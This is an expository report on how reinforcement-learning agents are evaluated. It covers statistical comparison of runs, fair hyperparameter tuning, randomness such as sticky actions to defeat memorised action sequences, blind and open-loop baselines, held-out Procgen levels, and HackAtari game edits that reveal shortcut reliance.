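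A *performance profile* is a curve that shows the share of runs that beat each possible score, so researchers don't have to choose one summary number. In the example, 7/8 of runs score above 0, 3/8 above 0.5 and 1/8 above 1. An algorithm whose curve is higher everywhere is better by any reasonable summary, but curves often cross. Agarwal and colleagues found that IQN, a successor to DQN, had a larger share of runs than Rainbow above any score of 2 or more, and a smaller share above lower scores. Which one ranks higher depends on how much a reader values very high scores.

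The *probability of improvement* compares two algorithms directly. On each game, every run of one algorithm is compared with every run of the other, scoring 1 for a win and ½ for a tie. These scores are averaged over all pairs and then over games. If algorithm X scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 on a game and algorithm Y scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, X gets 6.5 points from nine pairs, a probability of 0.72. The measure ignores the size of each win, so an algorithm that is always 1% better scores the same as one that is always twice as good. The team applied it to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and found that one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of beating an algorithm its developers claimed to have improved on. Several other claimed improvements had a probability of 50–70%.

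### Unequal tuning

More runs cannot make a comparison fair if one algorithm had better settings. These settings, called *hyperparameters*, are values such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training starts. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted 16 hyperparameters in DQN, 25 in Rainbow and 34 in Agent57, a later Atari algorithm. People who invent an algorithm usually spend months adjusting it, and may then run older algorithms with default settings chosen for a different task.

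Patterson and colleagues show how an algorithm can appear better because its competitor was not tuned for the test environment. On Lunar Lander, a simple algorithm they call DeepQ appeared much better than a freely available version of DQN, but the DQN code had settings tuned for another environment. Its performance improved greatly once they retuned it.

Tuning also inflates the winning score, as picking the best of many checkpoints does. *RLDISCOVER* selected its best algorithms from many candidates, then retested nine of them with independent runs. Seven scored lower than they had during selection.

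Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for every algorithm. For example, a researcher might try six values for an algorithm with one hyperparameter and a 3 × 2 grid for an algorithm with two. They also advise putting extra effort into tuning the older algorithms, even at the risk of giving them a small advantage, and testing them on environments where their inventors reported good results. The researcher should then run each algorithm again with its chosen settings and new seeds. This removes the inflation that comes from reporting the highest tuning score, but the new confidence interval doesn't account for the chance of having picked the wrong settings. To estimate that too, they suggest resampling the tuning runs many times with the bootstrap and choosing the best settings each time. The resulting scores can still be biased upward because each is a maximum,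 but their spread shows how much the tuned score depends on luck.

A high score may also depend on retuning the algorithm for every environment. Adkins and colleagues measure this by comparing the average score with the best settings for each environment to the average score with the best single setting for all of them. The difference is the algorithm's *sensitivity*. Suppose setting P scores 1.0 and 0.2 on two environments, Q scores 0.4 and 0.9, and R scores 0.7 on both. Separate tuning gives an average of (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, and the best single setting, R, gives 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

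The study applied this measure to PPO and six variants that rescale the numbers PPO learns from. Many researchers believed this rescaling would make PPO easier to tune. Each algorithm was run 200 times with each of 625 settings in each of five simulated-robot environments, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. The three variants that improved PPO's tuned score also increased its sensitivity, which a benchmark table of tuned scores would not have shown. In two of them, sensitivity rose by more than the score did.

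*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a benchmark that requires each algorithm to use a single hyperparameter setting across all environments. In simulated repeats of the experiment, this rule led to similar learning rates each time, while tuning for each environment separately led to widely different ones.

The largest recent measurement, by Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, covers agents that learn from recorded data instead of by trial and error. The team trained ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets, with about 200 settings for most combinations. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of cases, or 83% without outliers. However, many of the settings were poor, and among the best quarter the two kinds of variation were similar. Across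 49 datasets, an algorithm called IQL overtook another, BCQ, once the team had tuned both. Most of the improvement on the simulated-robot and navigation tasks came within 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking took longer to settle. A researcher with a limited budget may therefore learn more from trying more settings than from repeating a poorly chosen one.

### Whether rigorous benchmarking is affordable

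In *Position* (2024), Jordan, White and colleagues argue that a fair comparison usually takes too much computation to be a routine way of supporting a new algorithm. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments, treated the results as the truth, and drew simulated studies of 10 to 1,000 runs from them. With every environment weighted equally, 95% bootstrap intervals became reliable only at 50 or 100 runs per algorithm and environment (the paper gives both figures). At 100 runs, the intervals were still about 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

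Jordan and colleagues also tried weighting the environments so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights favoured it. Identifying the best algorithm could then take 1,000 runs or more, unless it was clearly ahead in every environment. Many well-known papers used one to five runs, and Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would require at least 20 to 50 times as much computing.

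Agarwal and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that a few runs are usable if researchers report the uncertainty. Their intervals worked with about ten runs per game, far fewer than Jordan and colleagues needed, but the tests differed. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, and they used the mean because it includes the disastrous runs that an IQM can drop. Even a reliable interval may be too wide to separate two similar algorithms, and Agarwal and colleagues' results show how many runs it can take to detect a 10% improvement. A few runs can therefore support a claim that one algorithm is much better than another, but they are seldom enough to rank similar algorithms.

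How long training runs take also depends on the environment. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built safety tasks for simulated robots that run on graphics processors, where agents train up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. Intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and the researchers chose to use ten. Agarwal and colleagues doubted that faster computers would solve the problem, because researchers also move on to more demanding environments. Training language models is one example.

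Reporting still varies. *CIG* (2026) uses five runs with an interquartile mean and stratified bootstrap intervals, which it calls the "community accepted way". *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations over five runs, except in two experiments that use three. Two papers are too few to show how common either practice is. Jordan and colleagues surveyed the field more systematically, but only covered papers from NeurIPS 2022. Of 144 reinforcement learning papers that were not purely theoretical, 131 included benchmark comparisons and 51 included experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works.

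Jordan and colleagues want explanatory experiments to become the main kind of evidence, with benchmarks as a check that an idea works elsewhere. In one example, they compared ways to make an agent explore a grid of four rooms. One method paid a bonus for rarely tried actions, and another restarted the agent in rarely visited squares. They measured how close the agent's policy came to the best possible value from every square, rather than only the return from the usual starting point. Restarting improved the policy over more of the grid, but none of the methods came close to the optimum everywhere. They had not expected this, and a ranking would not have revealed it.

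Adding training runs makes a measured difference more precise without showing what caused it. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world study, an agent with memory beat one without by 25 percentage points, mostly by keeping track of time rather than by remembering what it had seen. Counting steps helped because the reward shrank with time and each episode ended after 32 steps. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free agent of similar size the current step number, it came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory over 20 paired runs.

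## Testing whether an agent uses what it sees

In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, counting steps accounted for most of the advantage of having a memory. Some agents even score well without using any observations, as the replayer did in the corridor. This works when the same actions always produce the same game. The two main ways to find out whether a test rewards more than replaying are to add randomness to the environment and to test how well an agent does without seeing anything.

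### Playing Atari from memory

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the Arcade Learning Environment starts every episode of a game from the same state. Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm designed to exploit this, called the Brute. It stores everything it has tried as a tree, in which each path from the root is a history of actions and observations. It learns by repeating four steps:

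1. Follow the best path found so far, with an occasional random action to try something new.
2. When the episode ends, add the new path to the tree.
3. Work backwards along the path, setting the value of each action to its immediate reward plus the value of the best known action after it. Untried actions count as minus infinity.
4. Make random actions rarer at points in the tree that it has visited often.

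Suppose the Brute's first episode goes left, left, fire and earns 10 points at the end. In the second, a random action changes the second move to right, and left, right, fire earns 30. Working backwards, the Brute assigns a value of 30 to going right after the first move and 10 to going left, so the opening move is now worth 30. The third episode repeats left, right, fire unless another random action interrupts it. The Brute needs to try each action only once, because the game will respond the same way next time.

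In a 2015 comparison that Machado and colleagues cite, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In their own tests on five games, it scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but less on the other three. On Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it averaged 1.1 points against DQN's 32.2. Freeway is deterministic, so a perfect fixed sequence of actions must exist. The Brute didn't find it, probably because the chicken scores only by getting all the way across, which rarely happens by chance. A memoriser's low score therefore doesn't prove that a game requires an agent to look at the screen.

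### Sticky actions

To make replaying harder, Machado and colleagues added *sticky actions* to the environment. At each step, the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats the action it has just executed:

executed action at step t = the agent's choice at step t, with probability 1 − p

executed action at step t = the executed action at step t − 1, with probability p

They recommend p = 0.25. In this short example, the action sticks at steps 2 and 4:

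| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | up | left | left | fire | up |
| Does the last action stick? | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Executed action | up | up | left | left | up |

Suppose an agent's move left comes one step late and its shot never happens. An agent that watches the screen can see this and fire again, while an agent that replays a fixed sequence of actions carries on as if it had fired. If the sequence changes action ten times and each change has a 75% chance of happening on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

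The disturbance is milder than the example suggests, because the team held each chosen action for five frames and applied the rule at every frame. Most delays last a frame or two, and the chance that a new action is delayed for all five frames is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training, which ran for 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
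|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's Asterix score fell by 96% and DQN's by 11%. Both algorithms also trained with sticky actions, so the Brute had the chance to adapt. It failed because its tree treats every slightly different history as a new situation. After a few delays, the Brute reaches a point it has never visited and has no information about what to do.

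An agent's score can drop slightly under sticky actions for reasons other than memorising. When *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) repeated its main experiments with sticky actions, its agent still beat the human baseline, but its mean score fell slightly. The paper attributes the drop to a side effect on training, because part of the agent learns by predicting which action it took, and sticky actions make some of the recorded actions wrong.

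Researchers disagree about whether training should include the randomness. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes an algorithm that faced randomness in testing but, unlike most of its competitors, not throughout training. The algorithm achieved record scores on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer the same conditions in training and testing because they consider this closer to realistic tasks.

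### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers have used several other methods to discourage replaying. They differ in how much of the episode they disturb.

| Method | What it disturbs | What a memoriser can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No-op starts: the agent does nothing for a random number of steps | The starting state | Learn one sequence for each starting state |
| Human starts: the episode begins from a random point in a person's game | The starting state | Learn one sequence for each starting state |
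| Random action noise: a random action sometimes replaces the agent's choice | Actions throughout the episode | Replay a sequence in which single actions matter little |
| Random frame skips: each action lasts for a random number of frames | Timing throughout the episode | Replay a sequence in which exact timing matters little |
| Sticky actions | Timing throughout the episode | Replay a sequence in which exact timing matters little |

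Machado and colleagues note that Brute-like methods still perform well with either kind of random start. If the agent waits between 0 and 30 steps, for example, there are at most 31 games to memorise, and in Freeway the wait makes no difference. Human starts test more varied situations, but they change what a score means. An agent that enters a game of Pong near the end cannot win the full 21 points.

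The other methods can interfere with agents that do use what they see. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one random action near the edge can make the player lose a life. With random frame skips, an agent cannot react to anything that happens while its action is running. With sticky actions, it can stop pressing a direction before it reaches the edge and will probably stop in time.

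Some agents that memorise action sequences still work despite this kind of noise. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark based on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which each action had a 25% chance of starting one frame late. One of its baselines, JERK, ignores the screen and replays its best action sequences more and more often. It scored 1,904 on the test levels, more than PPO's 1,489 but less than Rainbow's 2,749. JERK averages the reward for each action sequence regardless of what appeared on the screen, so it still has information to use after a small delay, while the Brute does not. The benchmark also rewards progress to the right, and running right a sixtieth of a second late often works just as well.

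### Walking without sensors

Simulated walking seems to need observations more than Atari does, since a robot has to keep its balance. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this with *open-loop control*, which means choosing actions without using observations. They moved each joint along a repeating wave:

desired position of joint i at time t = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

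Here aᵢ sets the size of the swing, bᵢ its centre, and φᵢ how far the joint is ahead of or behind the others. The angle θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not. All joints share these two speeds. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, a joint swings between −0.4 and 0.6. If the speeds are 4π and 2π radians per second, one half of the cycle takes 0.25 seconds and the other half takes 0.5. A search procedure adjusts these few numbers using only the return of each episode.

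The team compared these oscillators with standard algorithms on five tasks, with a million training steps and ten runs each. The table gives mean returns.

| Task | Oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The oscillators beat PPO on three tasks and lost on two. (The paper lists the same mean and error for PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, so one of those entries may be a copying error.) SAC was far ahead on every task except Swimmer. A score at PPO's level on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent responds to what it senses, while SAC's best scores are higher than these oscillators reached. The oscillators also relied on a separate controller, which used the joints' actual positions to turn the desired positions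 into motor forces. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually have one.

They then disturbed one of the sensors, either by adding noise or by fixing its output at 0 or at 5. SAC's performance fell rapidly, while the oscillators were unaffected because they do not use sensors. However, SAC agents trained with noise on that sensor learned to ignore it and performed much better, so the ordinary SAC agents had been relying on a sensor they didn't need. Random pushes to the robot's body did worsen the oscillators' performance, because they cannot detect when the robot is off course.

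Finally, the team trained SAC and the oscillators in simulation to make a cat-sized, four-legged robot move as fast as possible, then tested both on the real robot over ten episodes.

| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands, which made the real robot jerk and could have damaged its motors. The oscillators' commands are smooth by design, which probably explains their advantage better than their lack of sensors does. The team also left out the usual techniques for preparing an agent for a real robot, such as varying the simulator during training. The result shows that a simulation score can be a poor guide to real performance, but it doesn't show that robots walk better without sensors.

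### Baselines that lack an ability

Researchers can find out whether a test requires some ability by entering an agent that lacks it, as they did with the Brute and the oscillators. If that agent scores well, a similar score from another agent is not evidence of the ability.

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. The researchers trained "blind" agents that received only the current time step and their own identity number. On several maps, these agents won as often as agents with full observations, and there were only four maps on which they failed to learn a good policy. On one map, blind agents learned nothing with a version of PPO but did well with another algorithm, QMIX. The researchers then redesigned the benchmark with random teams and starting positions, so that a fixed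 sequence of actions no longer works.

Baselines can also lack abilities other than sight. The simplest baseline does nothing, like the agent that returned empty responses on τ-bench. Ant gives one point per step for staying upright, so a robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps should score about 1,000 points, most of what the oscillators scored. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a do-nothing agent as a common baseline in its field. It also recommends a greedy agent, which simulates the next time step and picks the action with the best immediate result. The greedy agent doesn't plan beyond that step but performs well, so a learning agent has to beat it to show that planning ahead helped.

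In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) choose tasks for a memory benchmark by comparing a limited agent with one that has more information. In their version of Battleship, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. They compare an agent without memory to one that sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses. A large gap between the two agents' scores means that remembering could help, and a task without one is a poor test of memory.

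This comparison works only if the two agents are otherwise alike. On most of the standard simulated-robot tasks that Tao and colleagues examined, agents with memory and partial observations outscored agents without memory that observed everything. Missing information can't explain that result, so something else about the networks or their training must have affected the scores. The team therefore recommends fixing settings such as network size for each environment.

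### Checking the trained agent

A limited baseline shows what a test requires, but it doesn't show how another agent passes it. In the corridor, the replayer's perfect score doesn't mean that the coin-seeker ignores what it sees. Two studies of cooperating agents show that an agent that passes such a test may or may not be using what it sees.

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained four agents together on a game in which each picks an action and predicts the others' actions. Agents that could see their neighbours' previous actions scored 9.6 to 10.0, and blind agents scored 8.9 to 9.2. The team's measurements showed that the sighted agents' actions depended very little on what they observed. Like the blind agents, they had settled on fixed habits that their partners could predict. When the team replaced two of the four agents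 with ones that followed a preset cycle, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every type of agent.

The sighted agents could learn to use what they saw, but they had no reason to in the original game. When the team trained new agents alongside preset partners that started at a random point in their cycle, agents with memory learned to work out the cycle from their observations, while blind agents failed.

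A larger study found the opposite case, in which agents use information they don't need. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory in 37 cooperative scenarios, with ten runs each. Memory clearly improved the score in only 16. The study also measured how much an agent's history helps predict its next action once the current observation is known, and compared the result with the same measure on shuffled actions. In all 37 scenarios, the actions of at least some trained agents were statistically linked to their history, though the history did not necessarily cause those actions.

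A more direct check is to change one input and keep everything else the same. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does this with robot policies that receive written instructions. The simulated robot starts from the same position each time and receives the original instruction, the same instruction with a noun replaced, or a random sentence. If the robot still completes the original task when given a random sentence, it must be getting the task from the scene rather than the instruction.

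## Testing on new levels and altered games

Random delays stop an agent from replaying a fixed sequence of actions, but the agent can still memorize a level. It can watch the screen and correct for a late jump, yet know the route only because it has played the level thousands of times. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier maze experiments in which sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent memorization. Evaluators therefore also test agents on levels they have never played, or change the game itself.

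### Holding levels back

Researchers normally test an image classifier on pictures it was not trained on. Most video games have too few levels for this method to work well. Nichol and colleagues divided the Sonic levels into a training set and a test set, but agents learned few general skills from so few levels, which made progress hard to measure.

A level generator removes the shortage. It is a program that turns a number into a complete level, and the same number always gives the same level. Researchers call this number a seed too, but it is separate from the seed that sets an agent's initial weights. The evaluation has four steps:

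1. Choose a set of level seeds, such as 0 to 199, and train the agent only on those levels.
2. Stop adjusting the policy.
3. Run the policy on the training levels and average the returns.
4. Run it on levels made from other seeds and average those returns.

The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the two averages:

gap = average return on training levels − average return on held-out levels

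Cobbe and colleagues built the game CoinRun to measure this gap. The character starts at the far left of each level and a coin lies at the far right, with pits, saws and moving enemies in between. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and only the coin gives a reward. The researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a new level every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes.

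The table gives the percentage of levels completed. The small network is the one DQN's developers used for Atari. The larger one comes from IMPALA, a system that trains an agent on many machines at once.

| Training levels | Small network: training / held-out | Gap | Larger network: training / held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 / 80.3 | 18.9 |
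| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 / 98.3 | −0.2 |

When trained on 500 levels, both networks score almost perfectly on those levels, but the larger one scores higher on held-out levels, which shows that it learned more that applies to new levels. The gap between training and held-out scores can also shrink because the training score falls. Between 100 and 4,000 training levels, the small network's gap fell by 20.8 points, but 9.3 of those came from a lower training score. Readers therefore need the held-out score as well as the gap.

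The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap fell to about one percentage point only when the training set reached 64,000 mazes. On CoinRun, adding random actions during training raised scores on new levels more than standard remedies such as altering the images. Randomness can therefore help an agent generalise, but it cannot replace a test on new levels.

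### Procgen

One game is a narrow basis for conclusions about generalisation. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) added 15 games to CoinRun to form the Procgen benchmark. Each game's level generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. The standard test trains agents on 500 levels for 200 million steps. An easier mode uses 200 levels and 25 million steps, and needs about an eighth of the computing. In most of the games, agents did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

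The same paper shows how scores can mislead without held-out levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one led to the next and any failure ended the episode, roughly as in Atari training. In most games the agents learned to complete the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order, scores collapsed, because the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

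A small gap can also mean that an agent is bad at both sets of levels, so Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compares both scores with random play on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO for 8 million steps on eight of the games, with six runs per game, and tested every agent both by sampling each action from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. The table gives held-out returns for four of the games.

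| Game | Random play | Actions drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same networks score five times as much as random play when they sample actions from the policy, but only about half as much as random play when they always take the most probable action. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its most probable action can repeat a failing route forever, while a random one eventually finds the way out, though he did not isolate the cause. He also checked the evaluation code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. All 11 that used held-out levels sampled actions from the policy, but nine of them had no explicit setting for this, so the choice may have gone unnoticed.

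Heist, in which the player collects keys to reach a gem, shows why the comparison with random play matters. After 25 million steps, agents scored 6.94 on their training levels, well above random play. On new levels they scored 3.00, a drop of 3.94, while random play scored 3.15. The comparison shows that none of what the agents learned measurably carried over, which the drop alone would not show.

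Procgen is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests on levels from 200 onwards. However, published Procgen scores do not always come from new levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), which uses the games to compare training methods, reports returns on the 200 training levels.

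Agents have improved since 2020, but new levels remain difficult. Larger networks helped in the original experiments, and *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports a significant gain from a network that learns to ignore irrelevant relations between objects. On Procgen's scale, 0 is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the highest achievable score. Keshari's agents averaged 0.25 on training levels and 0.19 on new ones. He used a standard algorithm and little training, and better methods would score higher. In four of his eight games, including CoinRun, the score on new levels was at most 0.14, only slightly better than that of an agent trained without seeing the screen.

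### How far the test departs from training

A held-out level may differ from the training levels a little or a lot. One way to describe the difference is to treat each level as a set of values for a few variables, as *DiscoGen* (2026) does in its account of level generators. In the corridor from the start of this report, the variables might be the corridor's length, the coin's position and the wall colour.

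| Test | Example in the corridor | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New levels from the same generator | Training used lengths of 8 to 15 squares; the test draws new corridors from the same range | The agent will do about as well on other levels from this generator | Anything that the generator never varies |
| New combinations of familiar factors | Short corridors had red walls and long ones had blue; the test uses a long red one | The agent does not depend on that pairing | Values it has never met, and pairings nobody separated |
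| Out-of-distribution changes | The test corridor has 40 squares, or a locked door | The agent copes with this change | Other changes, even similar ones |

When test levels are a random sample from the same generator as the training levels, an agent's results on them can estimate its success rate on all levels from that generator. If an agent completes 80 of 100 held-out levels, its true rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. This estimate doesn't cover situations the generator never produces. CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right, so testing on more of its levels can't show whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or only to run right.

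A random split of levels is rarely a good test of whether an agent can handle new combinations of features, because the training levels usually contain most pairings already. Researchers have to leave a pairing out of training on purpose. Success on levels with that pairing then rules out one particular shortcut, such as using wall colour to judge how far to walk.

Out-of-distribution tests have no natural population to sample from, so each result mostly reflects the particular change the researchers chose to test. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) took agents trained on generated levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and tested them on levels designed by people. Agents trained on randomly chosen levels solved none of the first nine. Agents trained with ACCEL, which picks and edits levels to suit the learner, always solved level 1,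 solved level 4 in 30% of attempts and never solved level 15. An average over these levels would therefore depend heavily on which ones the researchers included.

### Making Atari games easier

Atari games have no level generator, but researchers can still alter them. Earlier studies tested DQN agents on the harder modes that some cartridges include, and the agents did badly. That result is hard to interpret because people also do worse when a game gets harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for changes that make a game easier, or at least no harder, for a person. If an agent's score drops after such a change while people's scores hold steady, added difficulty is less likely to be the cause.

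Their software, HackAtari, works by editing the console's memory while the game runs, because the games' source code is not public. In Pong, the computer-controlled paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The height of that paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, and an agent could play well by watching the opponent. To test this, the researchers made a "lazy enemy":

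1. Find the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed.
2. After each frame, check whether that speed is positive, which means that the ball is heading for the agent.
3. If it is, overwrite the opponent's height with its previous value.

In the altered game, the opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball. The ball moves as before, so a player who watches it is not at a disadvantage.

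Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames with sticky actions. For 15 of the games, people also played the original and one variation. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then the variation for 15 minutes each. The analysis covers 128 of the 160 people who finished, after exclusions for inactivity or technical problems. The paper also mentions 134 participants once, without explaining the number. The table gives scores on the original game and then on the altered one.

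| Game and change | Random play | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | −21 → −21 | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 0 → 1 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 2 → 1 | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Ms Pac-Man: different maze | 244 → 202 | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

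Some edits change how many points are available. In one version of Asterix, random play scores 2,062 instead of 219. The researchers therefore subtracted the random score from each result before computing the change:

change = [(altered score − random on altered) − (original score − random on original)] / |original score − random on original|

In Pong, PPO went from 38.6 points above random play to 5.6, a change of −85%. IMPALA's change was −10%, and people's was +55%.

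IMPALA did best of the ordinary agents and stayed above the human expert level on average, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. The other pixel-based agents lost more. Bowling appears to be one of IMPALA's 10 games, even though its raw score there rose from 45 to 62. The formula counts this as a loss because random play scores 90 in that variation.

The team also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions, or an image with everything except the objects masked out. Changes of colour barely affected most of these agents. In red-player Boxing, one scored 80, down from 94. SCoBots, which choose actions with a decision tree, had the smallest losses, at less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. However, no object-based agent scored any points in the safe version of Kangaroo.

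People improved in 13 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the edit replaces two banks with police cars but raises the reward for a robbery. In Ms Pac-Man they lost about 37% by the formula above. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people were tired after a stressful game, or had learned a safe route that did not fit the new maze. Either way, the new maze was not a simplification by the study's own definition, so the agents' larger losses there, between 67% and 98%, are weak evidence about shortcuts.

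### Does a lower score mean a shortcut?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts reward in training but isn't what the task is about. Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. A lower score on an altered game shows only that the agent depended on something the edit changed, which may not have been a shortcut. Some games support the conclusion about shortcuts better than others.

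Pong provides the best evidence for this. The edit changes only how the opponent moves, and earlier experiments found that hiding the opponent also hurt agents. Agents might still play worse simply because a motionless paddle looks unfamiliar. A sharper test would move the opponent's paddle to heights unrelated to the ball and check whether the agent follows it. The result also shows why it isn't enough to highlight the pixels that influence a network. These maps mark the ball and both paddles, which looks reassuring, but they don't show how the agent uses them.

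The Boxing result is harder to call a shortcut, because the player's brightness never changes in the original game and so reliably identifies the player. The agents seem to have learned what the boxer looks like too narrowly. The Breakout results fit this explanation. PPO scored 391 in the original game and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red.

In Freeway, waiting for a car to pass works only if the cars keep moving. PPO scored 8 in the version that people played, but 39 in another version where the cars stopped at the edge. It could evidently cross a road without traffic, and may have had trouble only when a stopped car was in its way. In Kangaroo, agents had earned their points by punching monkeys, and when the monkeys were removed, the agents did not rescue the baby kangaroo. This looks more like competent pursuit of the wrong goal than a misreading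 of the screen.

The comparison with people is also open to doubt, because ordinary adults bring decades of experience to a game. They know before they start, for example, that a parked car will not run them over. The researchers deliberately avoided professional gamers, whose general skill might have hidden any trouble in adapting, but this does not remove the advantage of everyday experience. Blüml and colleagues largely accept this point and conclude that agents need some of the same built-in assumptions about objects, causes and other players. The object-based agents partly test this idea, and they adapted better on the whole than the pixel-based agents. The comparison is not exact, because some object-based agents had trained for only 40 million frames.

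People also had advantages unrelated to intelligence. They always played the altered game last, after up to half an hour of practice, and beginners have plenty of room to improve. On a sample instruction page, Freeway players were told that all the cars had stopped, but the agents got no such notice. With eight or nine people per game, the averages are also imprecise. In Pong, the 95% interval for people was −18 to −10 on the original and −17 to −6 on the variation. Having half the players start with the altered game would separate the effect of the edit from that of practice.

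Another objection is that the agents never met any variation in training, so they had no reason to prepare for it. Watching the opponent's paddle works well in the only version of Pong the agent has played. Blüml and colleagues answer this only indirectly, noting that machine-learning researchers routinely test on held-out data and that DQN's developers presented agents as generalising past experience to new situations. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes a high Atari score as evidence of understanding the game, but it doesn't show that the same algorithms would fail after more varied training. Other results suggest that variety helps. The CoinRun gap nearly vanished with enough training levels. In *VIGOR* (2026), which tests simulated robots against visual distractions, an agent trained with varied backgrounds got the highest score when a difficult video played behind the robot.

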